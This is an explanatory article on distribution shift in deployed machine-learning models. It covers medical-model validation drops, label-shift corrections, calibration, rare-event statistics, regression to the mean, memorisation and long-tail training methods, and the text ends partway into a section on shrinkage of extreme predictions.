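# Distribution shift in deployed machine-learning models: rare cases, regression to the mean, and when not to trust a prediction

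## What distribution shift is, and the statistics needed to discuss it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Almost every deployed model is subject to some of it, because training data come from particular places and years and the model is then used in others. Accuracy usually falls as a result. The fall can go unnoticed for a long time, because the model's answers have the same form whether the input is familiar or not, and because a model can have a good average score but do badly on rare cases.

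Some of the clearest examples come from hospitals, because they learn what happened to each patient and can check the predictions. Epic Systems, whose software holds more than 325 million patient records, offers hospitals a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic's documentation gave the first version an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. The eleven sets of results behind that figure ranged from 0.54 to 0.72,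 all below Epic's range.

Other medical models lose accuracy in the same way. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a systematic review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of models that predict which patients will get too cold during surgery. Across 28 studies and 60,796 patients, the pooled C-index (equal to the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.84 on the developers' own data and 0.76 on data from elsewhere. The review *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* describes a model for detecting tears in the aorta that dropped from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital and recovered only to 0.74 after further training on local data. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, calls such losses "an expected consequence of dataset shift".

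Some of a loss like this can come from overfitting rather than shift. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training cases that would not recur even in new patients at the same hospital. More data from the same place corrects overfitting but does little for shift, so it matters which one caused the loss. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, a study of 328 dialysis patients at four centres, allows a rough separation of the two. The model scored 0.72 on the patients used to fit it, and 0.70 after resampling those patients to estimate the overfitting. When the researchers fitted the model at three centres and tested it at the fourth, repeating this for each centre, the pooled score was 0.60. Overfitting thus explains perhaps 0.02 of the 0.12 loss. Most of the rest is associated with the change of centre, though fitting on fewer patients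 must also have lowered the score. The hypothermia figures also suggest that overfitting explains little of the loss. Yesil blames local overfitting, but the pooled score in internal validation, which tests a model within its home data, was also 0.84.

Distribution shift is a problem in AI safety as well as in statistics. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed robustness to distributional shift among five practical research problems about accidents. Their running example was a cleaning robot whose habits, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. They grouped distributional shift with problems in which the designer has specified the right objective but the system still does harm because its training data were too few or badly chosen. They worried most about bad decisions that nobody notices or could have predicted. *Bridging Distribution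 Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs particular causes of shift with particular safety problems and argues that methods for one can serve the other.

### Three kinds of shift

Here x stands for a model's inputs (a patient's readings, the text of an email) and y for the outcome it predicts. The training distribution gives the probability of each combination of x and y in the training data, and the deployment distribution gives the same for the cases the model is used on. Either distribution equals p(x), how common each input is, times p(y | x), how likely each outcome is given that input. It also equals p(y), how common each outcome is, times p(x | y), how likely each input is given that outcome. The names for the kinds of shift depend on which factor changes between training and deployment. The examples here adapt the spam filter in Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* (2024).

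- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. Customers start to receive much longer emails, but the features that marked a message as spam still do.
- **Label shift:** p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Half the training emails were spam, and in real inboxes one in ten is.
- **Concept shift:** p(y | x) changes. Spammers adopt a new strategy, and wording that used to indicate an honest message now indicates spam.

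*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) gives the usual definition of label shift, in which p(x | y) stays fixed. Raschka's chapter mistakenly gives p(y | x) as the fixed part, which is the definition of covariate shift. The difference matters in practice. If spam becomes rarer while spam and legitimate mail each look as they did before, a given suspicious email is less likely to be spam than it was, and a filter that keeps its old probabilities will overestimate the risk.

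Real deployments mix the three kinds of shift. A hospital with fewer sepsis patients brings label shift, a new scanner alters the inputs, and a change in how doctors treat or record a condition can alter what the same record implies. The AUROC helps a little in telling them apart. It compares ill patients with well ones regardless of how many there are of each, so pure label shift does not change it. Something else must therefore explain at least part of the fall in AUROC for Epic's sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one contributor was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A prescription for antibiotics reflects a doctor's suspicion as well as the patient's condition, and doctors in different hospitals do not all prescribe at the same point.

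### Correcting for a change in how common an outcome is

Label shift is the kind of distribution shift with the simplest arithmetic. For example, a medical test might have 90% sensitivity (it raises an alarm for 90% of ill patients) and 95% specificity (it raises no alarm for 95% of well patients). Among 1,000 patients of whom 10% are ill, it raises 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so 67% of its alarms are right. In a clinic where 1% of patients are ill, the same test raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only 15% of its alarms are right, even though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

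A developer who knows the new frequencies can repair the probabilities without retraining anything. Multiply the predicted probability of each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

new p(y | x) = old p(y | x) × [new p(y) / old p(y)] ÷ (the sum of the same product over all classes)

In the example, a patient who set off an alarm at the first clinic had a 0.667 probability of being ill and a 0.333 probability of being healthy. The ratios are 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 for illness and 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 for health. Multiplying each probability by its ratio gives 0.067 and 0.367. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives a 0.15 probability of illness, which matches the result from counting alarms.

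The developer usually doesn't know the new frequencies and has to estimate them from unlabelled cases. One old approach estimates them from the alarm rate. If a fraction q of patients is ill, the test raises alarms on 0.90q + 0.05(1 − q) of them, so an observed alarm rate of 5.85% implies that q is 1%. Another approach, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Saerens and colleagues, starts from the old frequencies and corrects every prediction with the formula above. It then averages the corrected predictions to get new frequencies, and repeats both steps until the frequencies stop changing. Zhang and colleagues note that this approach needs accurate probabilities for every class to converge on the true frequencies.

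Both depend on p(x | y) staying the same, and they can be badly wrong if it changes. Suppose that specificity at the new clinic has fallen from 95% to 90%, with 1% of patients ill as before. The alarm rate is then 10.8%, and the backwards calculation puts the share of ill patients at 6.8%, nearly seven times the true figure. The alarm rate alone would not reveal the mistake.

In practice, frequency accounts for a good deal of the difference in how often alarms are right. Patel and colleagues cite two studies of Epic's first sepsis model at the University of Michigan that used the same alarm threshold and found almost the same AUROC. In one, 6.6% of patients had sepsis and 12% of alarms were right; in the other, the figures were 4.9% and 8%. By the formula, the lower frequency alone would have reduced the 12% to about 9%. But a site with less sepsis does not always have a smaller share of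 correct alarms. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second version, which each site had tuned on its own past patients, in four health systems, with thresholds set to catch 60% of cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 2.2% of patients had sepsis and 20% of alarms were right, compared with 5.9% and 13% at Michigan. MetroHealth's higher specificity, 96% compared with Michigan's 83%, outweighed its lower frequency of sepsis.

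### Uncertainty and calibration

A predicted probability can be uncertain for two reasons. Suppose that 3 of 10 past patients with one pattern of readings had sepsis, and 300 of 1,000 with another. A model could reasonably give 30% to the next patient with either pattern, but the estimate based on 10 patients is much less certain. Its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 14 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the estimate based on 1,000. This uncertainty about the risk itself is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and more data can remove it. Someone who knew that the risk was exactly 30% still could not tell whether the next patient had sepsis. This remaining uncertainty is called outcome noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, and data from more patients of the same kind does not reduce it.

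Noise and model uncertainty add up to the variance of the outcome. If the true risk q is itself unknown, the noise is the average of q(1 − q) and the model uncertainty is the variance of q. For both patterns the total is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With 10 past patients, about 0.021 of that is model uncertainty, and with 1,000, about 0.0002. Because the totals are equal, a doctor can't tell from "30%" alone which situation they are in. The difference matters under distribution shift, because an input unlike the training data ought to raise model uncertainty, whatever happens to the noise. What counts as noise also depends on the kind of data the model has. Adding a different kind, such as a new blood test, might make predictable what had been noise.

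Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its predictions that prove right. If a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 of them turn out to be ill. Calibration differs from ranking patients well. A model that gave everyone the hospital's average risk would be calibrated, but it would have an AUROC of 0.5 and be useless for telling patients apart. A model could also rank patients perfectly and still state twice the true risk for each one.

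Calibration also depends on both the model and the population, so a shift can break it without any change to the model. Label shift did this in the two-clinic example, where an alarm that was right 67% of the time at one clinic was right 15% of the time at the other. Covariate shift can also break calibration if the model's errors on different groups had been cancelling out. For example, a model might report 80% confidence for two groups of cases but be right 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other. If the first group has twice as many cases as the second, the model is right 80% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated. If the second group has twice as many instead, the model is right only 70% of the time but still reports 80% confidence.

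Statisticians often use a calibration slope to compare the spread of a model's predictions with the spread of the actual risks, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread correctly, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. In the dialysis study, *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, the slope was 1 on the development patients, as the fitting method guarantees. It was 0.36 in the pooled predictions for held-out centres, so a gap between two patients' predicted log-odds corresponded to a real gap about a third as large.

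Distribution shift affects alarm thresholds as well as probabilities. *Where risk becomes visible*, a study of screening for diabetic kidney disease, applied a model to a second group of patients without retraining it. In the original group, a cutoff of 0.571 limited false alarms to one in ten patients without the disease. In the second group, achieving the same rate required a cutoff of 0.812.

### The arithmetic of rare events

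Some cases are missing from the training data because they are rare. If a kind of case occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. For a 1-in-10,000 case and 10,000 examples, that is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%. The chance of getting exactly one is also about 37%, and one example is hardly enough to learn from. A 95% chance of at least one example requires about 30,000 draws.

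The same formula gives an upper bound on a model's error rate after a clean test run. Suppose a model makes no dangerous errors in n test cases. The highest error rate that would still give this result a 5% chance is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, p is very close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 300 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which for a model handling 100,000 cases a day would mean 1,000 dangerous errors daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. The bound holds only if the tests are independent draws from the cases the model will receive in use. A hospital that has never admitted a patient with malaria can put a tight bound on the rate of malaria among its own patients, but that bound does not apply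 to a hospital in another climate.

A rate estimated from only a few events is still imprecise. Its relative error is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of events, not cases, so a rate based on 4 events is uncertain by about half its size. *Large registries, rare outcomes and neutral/inconclusive machine learning results* (2026) describes a Spanish surgical registry with almost 750 repairs of one type of groin hernia, of which only 52 led to complications. The researchers tried to predict the complications with random forests, neural networks and several other methods, and none was better by a margin that would matter to a surgeon. They concluded that the choice of algorithm was not the main obstacle. Fifty-two events spread over many possible risk factors held too little information for any of the methods.

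### Regression to the mean

Small numbers cause another problem when someone picks out a result because it is extreme. Chance probably helped make it extreme, and that luck does not carry over to the next measurement, so the next one tends to fall nearer the average. This is called regression to the mean. Francis Galton (1886), in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, found it in the heights of 928 adult children and their parents. He averaged each couple's heights, after scaling up the mother's, and found that the children of unusually tall or short couples differed from the average by only about two thirds as much as their parents did.

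The general rule is simplest in standard units, which count how many standard deviations a measurement lies from its mean. If two measurements have correlation r and a straight-line relation, then

expected second measurement = r × first measurement

With a correlation of 0.5, something that measured 2 standard deviations above average the first time should measure about 1 above average the second time. Galton's two thirds is a slope calculated from heights in inches. In standard units, the same data give a correlation closer to one half, because the average height of two parents varies less than the height of one child.

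Suppose that each repeated measurement of the same thing is a lasting value plus a chance error, and that the errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance each time. Then r is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences. If chance supplies half the variance, r is 0.5, and the result after an extreme one should be about half as far from the average, even if nothing has happened in between to cause the change. The same rule applies backwards in time, and Galton's very tall children had parents who were, on average, less exceptional in height than they were.

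Anyone who monitors a deployed model will encounter regression to the mean. Suppose a model's yearly AUROC averages 0.65 across many hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next. A hospital that scored 0.53 this year should score about 0.59 next year if nobody changes the model. An engineer who retrained the model there in the meantime could easily mistake this expected gain of 0.06 for an effect of the retraining.

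How much regression to the mean to expect depends on how much chance affected the first figure. The worst result in the data of Patel and colleagues, an AUROC of 0.54, came from 233,875 patients and has a confidence interval barely 0.01 wide. Sampling error therefore explains almost none of it, and there is little reason to expect a better result from the next year's patients. The worst of the four dialysis centres scored 0.46, which is worse than random guessing, but it had only 70 patients, and a second sample of 70 would very likely look better.

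## Why few or typical examples leave a model weak on rare cases

A low score on a small group can be due to chance, but models also do badly on rare cases for reasons that would still apply in a second sample. The simplest reason is that developers usually train and judge a model by its average performance over all cases.

Training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong each prediction is. The usual target is the average loss over the n training examples:

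average loss = (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n) ÷ n

Each example counts equally, so a group of cases counts in proportion to its size. If a group makes up 0.5% of cases and the model gets 60% of them wrong, the group adds only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate (0.005 × 0.60 = 0.003). A change that cut the error rate on all other cases from 5% to 4.8% would lower the overall rate even if it raised the small group's rate to 90%.

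A model can be weak on rare cases even when it has plenty of data. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, simulated two overlapping clouds of points centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with 5% of the points in one cloud and 95% in the other. If each cloud has a standard deviation of 1, the boundary with the fewest errors misclassifies only 2.4% of all points but 35% of the rare class. A boundary halfway between the clouds misclassifies 8% of each class, which is more than three times as many errors overall. Most points in the overlap belong to the common class, so a model trained on average loss keeps total errors low by assigning them to it. That is still a bad choice if missing a rare case does much more harm than a false alarm.

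Neural networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example, so they do not have to fit a small group badly to fit a large one well. They can still fail on new examples from the small group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds had water behind them, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network correctly classified every training image and 97.3% of the test images, but only 60.0% of the test images in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Almost no training loss remained in any group, so the failure must come from what the network learned from its examples.

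### Too few examples to place the boundary

The boundary between two classes depends most on the examples near it, and a rare class may have almost none there. Many different boundaries then fit the training data equally well but classify new cases differently. In one of the bird models that Sagawa and colleagues trained, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. To allow roughly for this gap, they suggest adding C/√n to a group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. The added amount is ten times larger for a group with a hundredth as many examples as another.

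The natural remedy is to add examples of the rare group, and a later section covers how to find them. More examples of the common group help much less and can strengthen a misleading pattern.

### Typical examples that teach a shortcut

Most photographs of cows include grass, so a model can do well on typical photographs by relying partly on the grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image-recognition system labelled cows in a pasture correctly but missed a cow on a beach. A feature like the grass, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, is called a shortcut.

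Beery and colleagues measured the problem using photos from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of animal at 10 sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on other days at the same sites and at 9 new ones. The error was 19.1% at the familiar sites and 41.0% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so label shift probably explains little of the difference.

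To see how much the background mattered, the researchers trained and tested another network on images cropped to the animal. The error fell to 8.1% at familiar sites and 19.6% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap in percentage points, but the error at new sites was still more than twice that at familiar ones. Lighting, camera angle and the background left inside the crop could contribute to the remaining gap.

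More images from the same training sites barely improved accuracy at new sites. Accuracy on cropped images from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the available images from each training site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The researchers estimated from fitted curves that a species needed about 500 training images to reach a certain error rate at familiar sites and 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones. This 20-fold difference is rough, because the number of images explained only about a quarter of the variation between species.

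Sagawa and colleagues found a similar result in photographs of celebrities. They trained a network to tell blond hair from dark hair, using data in which few of the blond people were men. The data included 1,387 blond men, about 25 times the number of waterbirds on land, but accuracy on the worst group was only 41.1%. Although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, over a thousand examples were not enough to stop the network from relying on a pattern that worked for nearly everyone else.

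### Rare subgroups hidden inside one label

Sagawa and colleagues knew which backgrounds and attributes to check, but often nobody has recorded the feature that separates easy cases from hard ones. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for data in which one label covers several distinct kinds of case that nobody has marked.

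Their most serious example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. The researchers used an existing network for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, and then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had one. The AUROC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

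Drains appeared in 80% of the test cases, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, and the network was worst at finding those cases. The share of correct alarms was also lower without a drain, at 60% compared with 90%. Cases without a drain were a quarter as common, which may explain some of that difference but does not affect the AUROC. However, the three AUROCs are not quite consistent. If they all used the same X-rays of patients without pneumothorax, the overall figure should be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91.

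Subtle signs, as well as rarity, can make a subgroup hard for a model. A hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall and 90.0% for subtle fractures, which made up 38 of the 643 cases. Subtrochanteric fractures, which lie just below the hip joint, were rarer still, with 29 cases, but the model caught 95.7% of them. The researchers also examined limb X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". Metal implants were present in 11% of the abnormal images, and the AUROC for them was 0.98. Degenerative joint disease was present in 43%, but the AUROC was only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of those images had originally been labeled abnormal.

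This kind of human review takes a lot of a specialist's time, so the researchers also tried to find subgroups automatically. They clustered the test images by the network's internal representation of each one, then compared the clusters' error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% in the high-error one. For the limb X-rays, the clusters differed little in how often implants or joint disease appeared. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can fail. Training tends to make a network discard variation irrelevant to the label, so its representation may not contain the difference in image quality that causes the errors. Breaking results down by recorded attributes such as age and sex won't reveal that difference either, unless image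 quality is one of those attributes.

### Whether a model has to memorise rare examples

Some kinds of case are so rare that the training data contain a single example. The traditional advice is to avoid fitting such examples too closely, because they may be noise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model has to memorise them to be as accurate as possible when the data have a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of case together make up a substantial share of the total. Feldman defines memorisation of a training example as

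(the chance that the model gets the example right after training with it) − (the chance that it gets the example right after training without it)

A value near 1 means that the rest of the data were little help with that example.

In this argument, each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird in different poses. Suppose one subpopulation appears exactly once among n training examples. Its true frequency might be about 1/n, in which case about one more member should appear in the next n cases, and memorising the label will help. Or it might be an outlier that will practically never recur, and memorising it won't help. A single example isn't enough to tell which is true. A model that doesn't memorise outliers will therefore also miss the useful examples, so the best policy is to memorise both.

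Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen training examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation that appears once in the data. It equals E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] ÷ E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)], where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E is the average over such choices. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n. A model that guessed among ten equally common classes on all of these examples would have 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, of avoidable error. The lowest achievable error in Feldman's example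 is about 15%.

The argument assumes that the rest of the data do not reveal the label of an example seen only once, that learning this example improves predictions for its whole subpopulation, and that its label is more likely to be right than any alternative. It also requires many subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. If the tail contains only much rarer cases, ignoring them barely increases overall error. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) contrasts Feldman's model with models in which each class is a single noisy population and memorising rare noisy examples is unnecessary. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets, and warns that memorising can hurt if many labels are wrong.

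Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets, so that for each photograph they could compare networks trained on it with networks that were not. About 32% of the training photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by 2.6. That difference is small, and the results for individual photographs are better evidence. In the test set, 1,462 images (2.9%) depended noticeably on particular memorised training images of the same class, and 1,298 of those depended on just one.

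*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network trained on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet, with a penalty that suppressed memorisation. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, and its results on larger classes were mixed. This fits Feldman's argument, but such a strong penalty may also have suppressed other kinds of learning.

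Rare examples may also take longer to memorise. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that image generators memorise common examples before rare ones. If classifiers learn in the same order, stopping training early should hurt rare groups most. Sagawa and colleagues found results consistent with this on Waterbirds. When they stopped ordinary training early, average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group fell from 60.0% to 6.7%.

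### Resampling and reweighting

Developers can compensate for the effect of average loss by making rare examples count for more. Resampling repeats rare examples or drops common ones. Reweighting instead multiplies the loss on rare examples. If one class has 5% of the examples and the other has 95%, either method needs a factor of 19 to balance them.

Repeating or reweighting the same few images adds no information about what else the rare class can look like, and dropping common examples discards information about the common class. The effect of reweighting can also fade during training, as Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 small photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images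 the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared in networks without extra regularisation (constraints that limit how closely a model fits its training data).

The reason is that a network that already classifies all its training examples correctly can keep reducing its loss just by making its scores more extreme. Suppose that an example lies a distance m on the correct side of the boundary, and that the network multiplies distances by a scale c to produce its scores. When c is large, the usual loss on the example is close to e^(−cm). Giving the example a weight w changes this to

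w × e^(−cm) = e^(−c(m − ln(w)/c))

which is the same as moving the example ln(w)/c closer to the boundary. For a weight of 256, ln(w) is about 5.5, so the example effectively moves by 5.5 when c is 1 but only by 0.055 when c is 100. As training continues, c keeps growing and the movement shrinks towards zero. The network ends up near the boundary that lies as far as possible from the closest examples of both classes, whatever their weights.

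Earlier researchers had proved this for linear models, and Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that something similar happens in practical networks. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a theoretical account in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). The results of a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), agree with the original findings.

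Weights on training examples can still affect a network's predictions in some cases. L2 regularisation restores some of their effect by penalising large parameters, but the size of the effect then depends on both the penalty and the weights, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose the two together. The weights also keep some influence when training is short. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas developers typically use three or four. Dropping examples from one class, unlike reweighting, had a lasting effect on the networks' predictions.

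### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment acts on a classifier's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Menon and colleagues subtract a term that depends on how common each class was in training:

adjusted score for class y = score for class y − τ × ln(frequency of class y)

Here τ is a tuning constant, usually 1, and is unrelated to Feldman's τ. With two classes at 5% and 95%, the rare class gains ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 relative to the common one. The model then predicts the rare class whenever its original probability for that class was above 5%, instead of above 50%. This is the same as the correction for label shift with the new class frequencies set equal. In the two-cloud simulation, it moves the ideal boundary to the midpoint.

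A developer can apply the adjustment to a finished model or build it into the loss during training. Menon and colleagues judged both versions by balanced error, the average of each class's error rate. Building the adjustment into the loss reduced balanced error from 53.1% to 48.9% on ImageNet-LT and from 38.7% to 33.6% on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs.

Like the label-shift correction, logit adjustment needs accurate original probabilities and classes that look the same in training and in use. Both conditions are doubtful for a class with few examples. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) explains that a handful of images may represent a class poorly, so new members of the class may look different from the training data even if the world has not changed. The class frequencies implied by a model's outputs can also differ from those in its training data, according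 to *Prior2Posterior* (2024). Correcting for the implied frequencies improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points in 12 comparisons with existing methods.

Any such correction can also go too far. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares corrections on a dataset with 100 classes, where the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. All three versions in the table also use the paper's method of creating varied training images.

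| Accuracy | All classes | Many examples | Medium | Few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced resampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

Using both corrects twice for the same imbalance. Compared with logit adjustment alone, the combination gained 5.3 points on the rarest classes and lost 13.7 on the most common ones. Because logit adjustment works on labels, it can't help with a subgroup that has no label of its own. Raising the score for "pneumothorax" would produce more alarms for patients both with and without drains, and the model would be no better at recognising a collapsed lung without a drain.

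### Training on the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, uses groups that the developer defines, which can be smaller than a class. It replaces the average loss with the average loss in whichever group is doing worst:

group DRO loss = the largest, over all groups, of the average loss within the group

During training, the algorithm keeps shifting weight towards groups with high loss. Once a network fits every training example, no group has a high loss, so the algorithm has a problem similar to reweighting's. Sagawa and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary training on Waterbirds, on the celebrity photographs (CelebA), and on MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The shortcut in MultiNLI is that negative words such as "never" often appear in contradictions. The table gives test accuracy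 on the worst group.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, full training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, full training | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

When training stops early, the network leaves some examples unfitted, and the loss determines which ones. Under average loss they come largely from the small groups, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. The gains on the small groups came with a drop of 1 to 4 points in average accuracy, compared with full training on average loss. A strong L2 penalty worked about as well as early stopping on the two image tasks but did not help on MultiNLI.

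These results are compatible with Feldman's argument, even though the best models here did not fit all their training data. His argument concerns subpopulations with only one example, which has no others to share a pattern with. The smallest groups here had between 56 and 1,521 examples, enough to share a pattern that a network could learn.

Group DRO is hard to use in practice mainly because someone has to choose the groups and label every training example with its group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists later methods that need fewer group labels, for instance by concentrating on hard examples or retraining only a network's last layer. It adds that in medical imaging the records needed to define the important groups are often incomplete or missing. Group DRO can also fail when one group has much more outcome noise than the others. That group's loss stays high whatever the model does, so training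 concentrates on it instead of on groups that could still improve.

### Larger and pretrained models

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Larger, pretrained models will probably do better. Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before adapting it to a task, and a case that is rare in one hospital's records may be common in the larger dataset. A larger model can also memorise more examples.

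The older results are mixed. Beery and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and its error still doubled at new sites. BERT was also pretrained, and its accuracy on the worst group in MultiNLI was 17 points below its average. Menon and colleagues compared networks of 50 and 152 layers. With ordinary training, the larger network reduced balanced error on iNaturalist from 38.7% to 35.9%, but it didn't help on ImageNet-LT, where the error was 53.1% for the smaller network and 53.3% for the larger. With logit adjustment built into the loss, the larger network was better on both, by 2.5 points on iNaturalist and 1.0 on ImageNet-LT. On iNaturalist, changing the loss helped more than tripling the number of layers, since the smaller network with logit adjustment had an error of 33.6%, compared with 35.9% for the larger network without it. These balanced errors don't show whether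 the gap between common and rare classes narrowed, because balanced error also falls when a model improves on common classes.

For large language models, rare cases include facts that appear only a few times in the training text. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, say such facts make up most of the text's content and argue that existing evaluations obscure how models handle them. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) connects Feldman's argument to research on hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. That research uses the share of facts seen only once in training to set a lower limit on how often a model hallucinates.

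More data may not solve the problem if it also brings in new rare cases. In Feldman's example with Zipf's law, ten times as much data about the same 50,000 subpopulations would reduce the share of once-seen examples from 17% to about 2%. If the larger dataset also covered ten times as many subpopulations, the share would still be about 15%. A model trained on it would learn many more rare cases than before, but the data would also include new cases with only one example each.

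## Why predictions for extreme cases are pulled toward the average

Models that predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, tend to predict too little for the highest outcomes and too much for the lowest. There are at least three possible causes:

- **Correct shrinkage:** the inputs do not fully determine the outcome, so a forecast nearer the average has the smallest expected error.
- **Failure to extrapolate:** the training data contain nothing as extreme as the new case, and what the model learned from milder cases does not carry over.
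- **Reversion to a constant:** an unfamiliar input produces such a weak signal inside a neural network that the output falls back to a default value.

Of the three causes, only correct shrinkage needs no repair, but all three can look the same on a plot of predictions against outcomes. Much of the recent evidence comes from weather forecasting, where the outcome of every forecast is known within days. Weather researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about which cause was at work.

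### Correct shrinkage

Suppose a model has to give a single number c for all cases with the same inputs x, and its loss is the squared error. The expected loss splits into two parts:

average of (y − c)² given x = variance of y given x + (mean of y given x − c)²

The choice of c affects only the second part, which is zero when c equals the conditional mean, the mean of y given x. Training on squared error pushes a model towards this value.

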